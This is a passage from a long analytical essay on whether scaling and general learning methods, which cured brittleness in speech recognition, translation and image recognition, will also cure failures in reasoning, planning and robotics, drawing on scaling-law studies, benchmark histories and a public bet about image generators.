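# Do the successes in perception and translation predict cures for brittle reasoning, planning and robotics?

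## The argument from past successes and the three replies to it

Programs that recognise speech, translate text or name the objects in a photograph used to be brittle, meaning that they failed on inputs only slightly different from those they handled well. A strong accent or a chair photographed from above could make them fail. Learning from large amounts of data largely cured this brittleness. Some errors remain, but they are rare enough, over a wide enough range of inputs, for ordinary use. The argument from past successes is that the failures of current artificial intelligence (AI) systems in reasoning, planning and robotics will be cured in the same way, as many people now expect.

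1. Speech recognition, translation and image recognition were once brittle.
2. Sceptics took the brittleness as the sign of a deep obstacle, which a machine could pass only with built-in knowledge of language or of the visible world.
3. General learning methods, with more data and more computing power, removed the obstacle without that knowledge.
4. Today's failures in reasoning, planning and robotics resemble the old ones in the respects that made the cure possible.
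5. So general learning methods, with more data and more computing power, will probably cure these failures too.

Few people dispute the outline of the history. The sceptics' mistake is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that how deep a problem seems is a poor guide to whether learning can solve it. That is a reason to discount confident pessimism about robots, but it isn't enough to make good robots likely. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 4, the claim that the unsolved problems resemble the solved ones, and judging that claim requires knowing how these systems learn.

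### How the programs learn

Most of the early progress came from one kind of program, which takes an input A and quickly returns a simple response B. Andrew Ng described it this way in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), when he led the AI team at the Chinese company Baidu. Developers build such programs by supervised learning, for which they collect many pairs of A and B, such as recordings and their transcripts. The program guesses B for each A, and a training procedure measures the error and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce it. According to Ng, a speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

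Ng also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that any mental task that takes most people under a second can probably be automated now or soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on a security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The rule suits perception very well. It leaves open what happens with tasks that take an hour, and Ng saw no clear path yet to higher levels of intelligence. People rarely write down the right thought for each second of an hour's thinking, so the pairs of A and B needed to train a system on 3,600 one-second tasks are missing. Small errors also accumulate. If none are corrected, a chain of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, gives the right result only about 37% of the time.

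Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can learn from text that nobody has labelled. As the newsletter Construction Physics explains, a developer hides the end of a passage and has the model predict what comes next, so one passage yields many training examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). People therefore produce a huge amount of naturally occurring supervision (examples of input with correct output) just by writing.

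Imitation learning applies the same idea to action. A person steers a robot arm by remote control while a recorder stores the camera images and joint positions, and a model learns to predict the next movement. Reinforcement learning instead scores the system's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. Around 2016 Google ran what Construction Physics describes as an "arm farm", a group of robot arms that moved on their own and were scored as successful whenever they picked something up. Imitation needs somebody who can already do the task, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise success and enough early luck that some attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning can also use a simulator, where it is easier to make many attempts, but a skill learned there often works less well on a physical robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap.

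### What a scaling law promises

The case for scale, that is, for more data, larger models and more computing power, rests partly on a regularity. As any of the three grows, error tends to fall along a smooth curve. The general form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

L(N) = L∞ + A × N^(−α)

Here L is the error, or "loss", on material the model has not seen, and N is the amount of data (or model size, or computing power). L∞ is the error that remains however large N becomes. A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how steeply the error falls as N grows.

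Suppose that α is 0.3 and the floor is zero. The error halves when the data grows by a factor k such that k^(−0.3) = 1/2, which gives k = 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Halving the error three times therefore takes about a thousand times the data. A floor above zero increases the data needed. If a system errs on 10% of inputs and the floor is 4%, getting to 5% means cutting the removable part from 6 points to 1, which takes about 390 times the data.

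The value 0.3 is realistic for two of the old successes. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on increasingly large subsets of the same datasets and fitted curves to the results. The last column below is calculated from their exponents, with the floor set to zero.

| Task | What the error measures | Exponent α | Data needed to halve it |
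|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Wrong first choice of label | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | about 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy, a measure of surprise | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Even among the past successes, the resources needed for a given improvement differed more than twentyfold between speech and translation. The last row uses a different measure of error, so it can't be compared directly with the others. But language models became very useful even though their curve was the flattest of the four, which shows that a given drop in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in usefulness.

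Hestness and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 25 pictures per category, their image models did hardly better than chance, which with 1,000 categories means being wrong 99.9% of the time. Error followed the power law only beyond that point, and they expected the improvement to stop at some irreducible error. So when a robot nearly always fails, an observer cannot tell from its failures alone whether it is far from any cure or simply has too little data to have reached the part of the curve where the power law holds.

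It seems safest to use a scaling law only for modest extrapolation within the field where it was measured. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the curve for a task without making it steeper, and that the steepness differed between tasks. The mainstream explanation is that the exponent, which sets the steepness, comes from the statistical structure of the data. If so, a curve for speech cannot be used to calculate figures for robotic grasping. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes instead that, within a broad class of models, changing the architecture or data alters the coefficients but not the exponents. Even if that is right, researchers would still have to measure the coefficient in each new field before predicting how much data it needs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that exponents can depend on how researchers preprocess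 the data, and that the power-law form may partly be an artefact of curve fitting.

### The two essays

The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and pleases them but later holds back progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation through search or learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he attributed the pattern ultimately to the exponentially falling cost of computation.

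The pattern is striking, but Sutton drew it from four fields in which general methods had already succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such methods fail or how long they may take to succeed. By his own account, success in Go came 20 years after success in chess. The essay is also advice about which research strategy wins in the end, so a reader can accept it and still think that household robots are decades away.

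A year later, the essayist Gwern proposed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* a mechanism by which scale might produce reasoning, which Sutton's history lacks. Gwern was responding to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. The essay traces how a model's prediction error falls during training. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character of text. Learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, while people reach about 0.7. The remaining gap between a good model and a person consists of rare, hard cases, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. Even guessing "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the error.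 Gwern therefore argues that a model learns the easy regularities first and, if it keeps improving, must eventually learn whatever logic and common sense the text depends on.

This is a good argument about what a perfect predictor of text would have to master, but it doesn't establish that training can produce one. Gwern himself acknowledged that the signal from logical reasoning might be so faint that learning it would take more text than exists, or that the networks might stop improving without a different design. He took GPT-3 as evidence against these worries because its loss kept falling along the predicted curve, and two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis "holds up". The mechanism is also limited to what people write down, which includes at least some of their reasoning but not physical details such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass.

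### The strict and the broad reading

Read strictly, "learning will cure it" means that the same training method will cure the failure with more data and compute. Read broadly, it means that general learning methods, possibly with new training signals, will cure the failure once scaled up.

The same evidence can support one reading and count against the other. Suppose a model that has only learned to predict text solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems, and a model ten times larger solves 32%. Developers then train the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using a program that checks its answers, and it solves 80%. This counts against the strict reading, because a tenfold increase in scale barely improved the result. It supports the broad reading, because a general method with a new training signal produced the large gain without anyone writing rules for solving equations. People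 will call this a defeat or a victory for scaling depending on which result they remember.

Sutton holds a version of the broad reading but rejects the strict one. Many people cite his essay in favour of ever larger language models, yet in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) he doubted that such models are the right starting point. He argued that they copy what people say and get no feedback from the world on whether it was right. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

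Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also holds the broad reading and is far more hopeful about language models. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that only a few things matter, including computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, and an objective that can keep scaling. Two such objectives are predicting text and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning. He reported that reinforcement learning now shows the same kind of steady gains that text prediction did. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as Patel said to him, no scaling law for reinforcement learning is publicly known. Amodei was slightly unsure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

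The broad reading is easier to defend, but it risks becoming empty. If any new signal counts as "general learning", no failure could be evidence against it. To avoid this, the reading should count as wrong about a field if the cure came from hand-written knowledge of that field, or if failures persisted after developers had supplied a suitable signal and a great deal of compute.

### Three replies

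The supervision reply is that the old successes relied on data that the new fields lack. People had already translated documents and captioned speech for their own purposes, as three Google researchers pointed out in 2009. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Construction Physics, estimates that there are around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and robotics has no comparable public stock of data. Reasoning is a mixed case, since finished proofs are plentiful but records of the thinking behind them are scarce. If the reply is right, progress should be quick where supervision already exists or someone finds a substitute, such as an automatic check (a program that tests whether an answer is right), and slow elsewhere, however large the models grow. A lasting cure in a field with neither would be strong evidence against the reply, and so would persistent brittleness in a field with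 plenty of both. The reply is a much bigger problem for the strict reading than for the broad one, because a substitute is a new training signal.

According to the combinatorial reply, the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Accents and camera angles pose a statistical difficulty, since they vary greatly but each new example covers a little more of the variation. Planning is combinatorially difficult because there are so many possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 100 billion billion plans of twenty. No collection of examples covers more than a tiny fraction of these, and theorists have results about how hard the worst cases are for some families of planning problems. On this view, a learned system should do well on short problems and fail badly on longer ones, and extra scale should extend the length it can handle by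 only a few steps. A system that stayed accurate as problems grew, with only a modest increase in computation, would be strong evidence against this view. Sutton's own cases are already some evidence against it, since chess and Go have an astronomical number of possible games and yet general search and learning mastered both. But a program can play itself at these games millions of times and always know how it did, because they have exact rules and an undisputed winner, which much real planning lacks.

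The third reply, Moravec's argument, appeals to evolution. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, perception and movement are hard for machines because evolution refined them for so long, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and easier to reproduce. On this view, robotics differs in kind from the tasks that machines have mastered. It should lag behind reasoning even with comparable effort and data, and machines should master the oldest skills last. Robots that learned to walk or grasp reliably through the same general methods that worked for text would be evidence against this view, as would a recent, abstract skill that stayed out of reach. The argument offers only limited support to a general sceptic, because it gives no reason to expect trouble with mathematics, and the past successes include sight and hearing, which are very old. Nathan Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like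 GenAI?*, contrasted the argument with scaling laws and noted that it rests on observation rather than theory. He leaned towards slow progress in robotics because nobody can scrape robot data from the web and control seems to get harder as movements get finer, but he granted that data might eventually overcome the problem.

### Which resemblances matter

How well a few past successes predict another depends on which features the cases share. In speech recognition, translation and image recognition, the answer is usually short, people supply examples of it in bulk, and a mistake on one input does not affect the next. If the successes depended on those features, they are weak evidence that a robot will be able to carry out forty movements in a row in a stranger's kitchen. But that task may be within reach if all they required was a signal to learn from and enough varied data.

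Experiments can test whether robotics shares features with the past successes, and at least one feature, error that falls predictably as varied data grows, does appear there. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people used hand-held grippers to record simple tasks, such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 environments. As the number of places and objects in the recordings grew, the robot's shortfall from a perfect score in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects fell roughly as a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 environments, one object in each and about 50 demonstrations per object, success reached around 90% on each of four tasks. The evidence is thin, because each fitted line rests on six points and every model learned a single task.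 The experiment also did not attempt what Lambert most wanted to see, a robot that does something entirely different in a new environment.

Five questions bring out the features on which the inference depends, whatever the field.

- Where does the supervision come from? People may produce it anyway, developers may pay for it, or a program may generate it by checking answers.
- How does the difficulty grow with the problem? Accuracy on short problems can hide a collapse on longer ones.
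- How old is the skill in evolution? Moravec's argument stands or falls with the answer.
- What brought the improvement? If it was more of the same training, both readings gain. If it was a new signal, only the broad one does, and if engineers wrote the crucial knowledge in by hand, neither does.
- What still fails? A high average score can coexist with errors on slightly altered inputs, and those errors are what brittleness means.

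## Speech, translation and image recognition

### Speech recognition and the claim of human parity

Researchers score speech recognisers by their word error rate. They count the words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide by the number of words in a reference transcript. A rate of 5% means about one mistake in twenty words.

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the best recognisers of the day with human listeners on six collections of recordings. On strings of spoken digits, the best program got 0.72% wrong and people got 0.009% wrong, an eightyfold difference. Machines fell further behind in noise, on poor lines and in spontaneous talk. They were also brittle because developers tuned each program to one collection, for instance by limiting its vocabulary or training it under the test conditions, which generally made it do worse on the others.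 No single program was best on every collection, so Lippmann used the best one for each.

These recognisers already learned from data. They used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly the parts of individual speech sounds, and estimate how likely each state is to produce the recorded sound. A mixture of bell-shaped curves described the sound of each state. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the curves with a deep neural network, which passes the sound through many layers of adjustable units. The word error rate on recorded phone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems were trained on 309 hours of speech. In a 2012 review, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported that the older method needed about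 2,000 hours, roughly six times as much, to reach 18.6%.

Five years later Microsoft announced that its recogniser had matched people at transcribing conversation. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested it on Switchboard, a set of phone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and on CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. To measure human performance, they added the same recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service, without comment. IBM doubted the result and hired its own transcribers, whose results Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*.

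| Transcriber | Errors on Switchboard | Errors on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after a colleague's check | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The human error rate clearly depends on how much effort the transcribers make. IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 times the length of each recording on the first pass alone. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) also points out that a conversation has no correct transcript independent of the ones people make. Some of the remaining "errors" are therefore probably disagreements between listeners.

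The CallHome column matters more for brittleness because it shows how IBM's system did on speech unlike most of its training data. The system was within half a point of IBM's best human transcriber on Switchboard, but made about 50% more errors than the transcriber on CallHome, which consists of calls between friends. Saon and colleagues gave two reasons: 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training recordings, and almost all the training speech was like Switchboard, with only 15 of about 1,975 hours coming from CallHome.

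The range of speech that programs can handle has widened a great deal since then. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking, which covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026. The best had an average error of 5.42% on short English clips from eight datasets, which include meetings, company earnings calls, audiobooks and speeches in the European Parliament. This figure can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 5.8%, because the recordings differ and the scoring ignores fillers such as "um". But one program now handles material for which Lippmann would have needed several. Noise is also much less of a problem. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports a comparison of two popular systems with native British listeners, using speech in static or pub noise, recorded with or without a face mask. The latest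 version of OpenAI's Whisper did better than the listeners, with one exception.

### Moore's forecast

Speech recognition also offers a rare chance to check an old forecast about scale. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), Roger Moore asked how much recorded speech the programs of the time would need to match a human listener. He plotted published error rates for news broadcasts against the logarithm of the hours of training speech, which ranged from a few minutes to 140 hours, and the points lay close to a straight line. In one series the error fell from 26.4% with 8 hours to 21.0% with 140, or a little over 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training speech.

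Moore then extended the lines to about 10,000 hours, his estimate of how much speech a ten-year-old has heard. With that much training, a recogniser would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. Reducing the error to near zero would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours, depending on the series, or 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. He concluded that more data alone would not be enough and the field needed a method that would change the slope of the line. In the first version of the argument, *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), he had suggested that researchers might be "squandering" the data they had.

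He was right that the method had to change. The line through the series quoted above gives an error of about 16% at 2,000 hours. Microsoft used about that much speech and reached 5.8% on phone conversations, which Lippmann had found harder for machines than read news. In 2003, the strict reading would therefore have been a bad guide to speech recognition and the broad reading a good one, because the replacement was another general learning method and nobody had to write down the rules of English pronunciation in more detail.

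It is less clear whether the slope changed. Xiong and colleagues trained one of their networks on 300 hours of speech and again on 2,000, and its Switchboard error fell from 7.7% to 6.6%. As a power law, that is an exponent of about 0.08, the same as in Moore's series. Two estimates from different material are weak evidence, but they fit the finding of Hestness and colleagues that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. On CallHome, which was less like the training speech, the same extra data reduced the error from 17.0% to 12.5%, an exponent twice as large. Switching to neural networks for predicting likely word sequences lowered the Switchboard error from 8.6% to 6.6%, a larger drop than the extra 1,700 hours of speech produced.

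Moore's totals also depend on the curve he chose. A straight line against the logarithm of the hours eventually reaches zero. A power law through the first and last points of the same series never does, and it predicts an error of about 9% at 10 million hours. OpenAI trained Whisper Large v3 on about 5 million hours of speech in many languages, most of it transcribed by an earlier Whisper, and Srivastav and colleagues measured an average error of 7.44% on the short English clips. Recognisers became useful without coming near the zero in Moore's calculation, because people also make mistakes and can tolerate a few from a machine.

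### Why speech and translation came first

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued that the supply of training examples helps explain which problems are solved first. They noted that the biggest successes in learning from language had been speech recognition and translation, even though these are much harder than sorting documents by topic, which requires a program to extract only a few bits of information from each document. The European Union and news agencies translate every day because they need to, and broadcasters caption their programmes, so training examples for both tasks already exist "in the wild". Tasks such as sorting documents by topic are not part of people's daily work, so somebody has to hire skilled annotators to create the examples, which is slow and expensive, and the annotators often disagree.

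Halevy and colleagues also argued that although the number of possible sentences is infinite, people care about only a limited number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples may come close to covering everything a task needs. Their example was a program that fills a hole in a photograph with material from other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and well with millions. This directly challenges the combinatorial reply, but it works only where the cases people actually meet are far fewer than the possible ones, which is true of holiday photographs but may not be true of long plans.

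Translation is the clearest case for their argument. The systems of 2009 relied on huge tables of phrases, each with its likely translations. They handled short, common phrases well but struggled when a translation depended on words far apart in the sentence. In German, for example, the verb often comes at the end of a clause, and a program that worked a few words at a time could misplace or omit it. The neural networks that replaced the tables process the whole sentence before producing the translation word by word, so words at the beginning can affect how the end is translated.

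BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation, measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with one made by a person. On the English–German test of the 2014 Workshop on Machine Translation, an annual competition, the best phrase-based system scored 20.7. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google reached 28.4 with the transformer, the design that today's language models also use. They trained it on about 4.5 million pairs of sentences, many of them from the proceedings of the European Parliament. When Google compared its first neural system with its phrase-based one in 2016, human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average in the neural translations, though the test used simple sentences out of context.

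In 2018 Microsoft claimed human parity for Chinese–English news translation. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) that raters preferred the human translator more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences. Reading a whole document can expose inconsistencies, such as a sentence that uses a different word for the same thing than the sentence before. In 2024, when general language models were among the best entrants in the annual machine translation competition, the organisers still put "MT Is Not Solved Yet" in the title of their findings. Translation between major languages has nonetheless met the standard for a cure, since people rely on it every day for ordinary reading.

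The argument about found data needs two corrections. First, the parity result in speech recognition, one of the argument's examples, depended largely on commissioned data. Switchboard and its larger successor, Fisher, are research collections of telephone conversations that strangers held on set topics and transcribers wrote down. Second, a task that lacks found data can sometimes use data from a task that has plenty. Performance on some of the tasks that Halevy and colleagues considered short of examples, such as finding the names in a text, improved sharply once researchers first trained a network on ordinary text and then adjusted it with a modest number of labelled examples.

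### ImageNet and the price of a label

By 2009 the web had plenty of photographs, but few came with a reliable list of what was in them, so computer vision lacked the outputs for its training examples. Older systems used measurements that engineers had designed, such as the directions of the edges in each patch of a picture, and trained a simple classifier on them. A chair seen from behind or half hidden by a table produces different edges, so the classifier often missed it.

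Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that they presented in 2009. They gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to check whether each picture matched its proposed label. Several workers judged each picture, and their votes settled the answer. The collection grew to about 14 million pictures. An annual contest used 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, to train programs. A program's answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among its first five guesses.

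In the 2012 ImageNet contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. By 2015, a much deeper network from Microsoft had reduced the error rate to 3.57%. A researcher who had practised on the categories had an error rate of 5.1% on a sample of the test images, and many of the errors were on dog breeds. The test can now measure little further improvement, because about 6% of the labels in its validation set are wrong, as Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021.

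People had to create the labels that made this possible, which was affordable because the question was so easy. Nearly anyone can tell in a second or two whether a picture shows a bicycle, so the work needed no skilled annotators, and a few votes could settle doubtful cases. Naturally occurring supervision therefore seems better treated as the cheapest kind than as a requirement. Whether a field can follow depends on how much each example costs and how many it needs. Examples cost much more in robotics, where somebody may have to steer a machine through the whole task.

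Even for images, there is a limit to how much labelled data can be bought. Gupta (2017), in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, credited vision's progress partly to large labelled datasets, but noted that the available datasets had hardly grown since 2012, while networks had gone from 7 layers to 101. The next big increase in data came from pictures that people had already paired with text.

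### How found data reduced brittleness

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Alec Radford and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly on the first guess without using any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures, the same share as a standard network that had trained on them.

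The two networks performed very differently on ObjectNet, a test that uses photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its back. The standard network got 32.6% right and CLIP got 72.3%. Nobody could have told from the ImageNet scores alone that the standard network was far more brittle.

The same thing happened in speech. Radford and colleagues trained the first Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). On a standard test of clearly read audiobooks, Whisper had an error rate of 2.7%, the same as a rival that had learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks. On a range of other recordings, Whisper's average error rate was 12.8%, compared with 29.3% for the rival.

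Both comparisons mix several causes, since the networks also differed in design and size. Alex Fang and colleagues separated these causes for CLIP in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They varied the data, its quantity and the training method, and concluded that the diversity of the pictures explained most of the gain. This suggests that commissioned data was enough to bring the error on a particular test down to human level, while the resistance to small changes came mainly from varied data that people had produced for their own reasons. It also strengthens the supervision reply, because a field may be able to buy enough examples for an impressive demonstration but not the variety it needs for ordinary use.

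### What is still uncured

Long and informal recordings remain harder than short clips. In the ranking by Srivastav and colleagues, the lowest average error rate on long English recordings was 7.32%, and the lowest for a system with openly available parameters was 9.73%. These recordings include interviews and earnings calls, in which people interrupt and correct themselves.

Speech recognition is much less accurate in less common languages, apparently mainly because there is less training data for them. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's error in a language halved for roughly every sixteenfold increase in training speech for that language. By that rule, a language with 10 hours of recordings has between five and six times the error of one with 10,000. Languages with their own scripts, or distant from the rest of the training data, often did worse than the rule predicts. The known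 remedy is more recordings, which don't exist. Training one model on many languages helps only up to a point, and Srivastav and colleagues found that versions of NVIDIA's recognisers that covered more languages lost some accuracy in English.

Adversarial images still fool networks in image recognition, a supposedly solved field, though a decade of scaling has reduced the problem. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a pixel change too small for people to notice can make a network name the wrong object. Attackers search for such changes deliberately, so a network that is right on almost every ordinary picture can still fail. The main defence is to generate attacks during training and teach the network to resist them. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to this defence in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using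 CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Networks can classify the unaltered pictures with close to 100% accuracy. The team's best network was 74% accurate under attack, and the fitted curve levelled off at around 90%. Even modest gains would require impractical amounts of computing power. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because people also misread some of the altered pictures.

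Models that combine pictures with language have also failed at things a small child can do. *Vision language models are blind* (Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on questions such as whether two circles overlap and how often two lines cross. The models averaged about 58%, and the best reached 78%. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (An Vo and colleagues, 2025) altered pictures of familiar things, adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. Accuracy averaged 17%, because the models tended to give the usual number.

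Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems count. The type of error is more informative. A model trained on countless pictures of four-legged dogs is likely to answer "four" even when the picture shows five legs, and more pictures of ordinary dogs would only strengthen that habit. Varied data cures brittleness only for the kinds of variation it contains, and it won't contain five-legged dogs unless somebody adds them.

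### What the three fields share

The answers in speech recognition, translation and image recognition are short or can be split into short pieces. An image label is a single choice. A transcript can run to thousands of words, but the evidence for each word lies mostly in a second or two of sound and a few neighbouring words. Translation is a partial exception. As expected, it remains weak where a choice in one sentence must agree with one made several sentences earlier.

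Researchers could find or buy plenty of examples for speech recognition, translation and image recognition, and a person could produce or check one without knowing how a machine might do the task.

Users also tolerate occasional errors. The best current recogniser has an error rate of 5.42%, or about 16 mistakes in a page of 300 words, and most readers will still follow the page. Many of the mistakes are trivial. The most common substitution by Microsoft's system in 2016 was to confuse "uh" with "uh-huh", and Xiong and colleagues found that both machines and people mostly dropped or inserted small words such as "I" and "it". A wrong word also doesn't change the rest of the recording, whereas a robot's mistakes accumulate. If a robot had the same 5.42% chance of failing at each of forty movements and could not repair its mistakes, it would complete the whole task about 11% of the time. An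 error rate good enough for dictation would make such a robot useless, unless it could notice its mistakes and recover from them.

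## Two public tests of whether larger models stop making old mistakes

Anyone looking back at speech recognition already knows the outcome, so it is easy to choose facts that fit it. Two disputes about newer systems avoid much of this problem because people set the test before they knew the result. One is a bet about image generators. The other concerns a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised patterns would be of little use.

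### The bet on image generators

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, draws pictures from a written description, or prompt. Its pictures tended to contain the right things in the wrong arrangement. If the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, the lipstick could end up on the astronaut, where it would be more plausible. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to put parts together as a description specifies.

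In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts predicting that a few months of research would fix such mistakes, and guessing that a slightly better language model would be enough for most of them. A reader using the name Vitor disagreed, and thought the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world. Vitor called fixing them "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. They bet $100. Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose staff later judged some of the pictures, described the bet as a test of whether bigger but not fundamentally different models would remove most of the errors.

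On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
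- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if at least one picture in ten was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Readers protested, so Surge AI asked its labellers to judge the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The thing on the llama's tail looked more like a globe than a bell, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

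In January 2024 the labellers tried again with DALL-E 3, which got the cat and the farmer right. It still failed to put a bell on a tail, a key in a mouth or lipstick on a fox, as Edwin Chen of Surge AI reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. By the end of that year, Google's Imagen 3 had got four of the five prompts right according to one enthusiast, and three according to Alexander. On the agreed date, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

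Ten attempts per prompt is generous. A generator that gets a prompt right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture, though few people would say its problem was fixed. GPT-4o didn't need the extra attempts. Alexander was right about the outcome, but it took at least two and a half years rather than the "few months" he predicted.

### How much came from better captions

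Like CLIP, image generators learn mostly from pictures on the web and the text beside them. The text is plentiful but often describes the picture poorly. Somebody who posts a photograph of a red ball on a blue box may write "finally tidied the playroom". A generator can't learn what "on" means, or which colour belongs to which object, from captions like that, however many it sees.

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the report on DALL-E 3 by James Betker, Gabriel Goh and colleagues, suggested that this was why generators ignored words or confused their meaning. The team trained a separate program to describe pictures in detail and used its descriptions as training captions. According to The Decoder, they first trained three experimental image models: one on human captions, one on short machine-written captions and one on detailed machine-written captions. They concluded that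 detailed captions substantially improved how well a model follows its prompt. The AI writer Louis Bouchard notes that 95% of the captions used to train DALL-E 3 were machine-written.

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* reports a separate experiment with smaller gains in the same direction. After researchers rewrote the captions for an image generator's training pictures, the generator's score for placing objects correctly rose from 57.6 to 62.4, but its average counting error fell only from 1.44 to 1.32.

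Size helped too. In 2022 Google trained its image generator Parti in four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and the largest followed complicated prompts visibly better than the smallest. But nobody has published an experiment that measures how much of the progress between 2022 and 2025 came from size and how much came from captions. DALL-E 3 still failed three of the five prompts, so rewritten captions, as OpenAI first used them, were evidently not enough. GPT-4o also had a different design, in which the language model itself produces the picture, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

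The bet is therefore weak evidence for the strict reading, since the winning model was much more than an enlarged DALL-E 2. It is good evidence for the broad reading, because nobody wrote rules about where lipstick goes, and the fix OpenAI documented was a better training signal supplied by another learned program. The supervision reply also holds in a modified form, since hundreds of millions of captions were of limited use for teaching a skill they rarely described.

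### Marcus's objections

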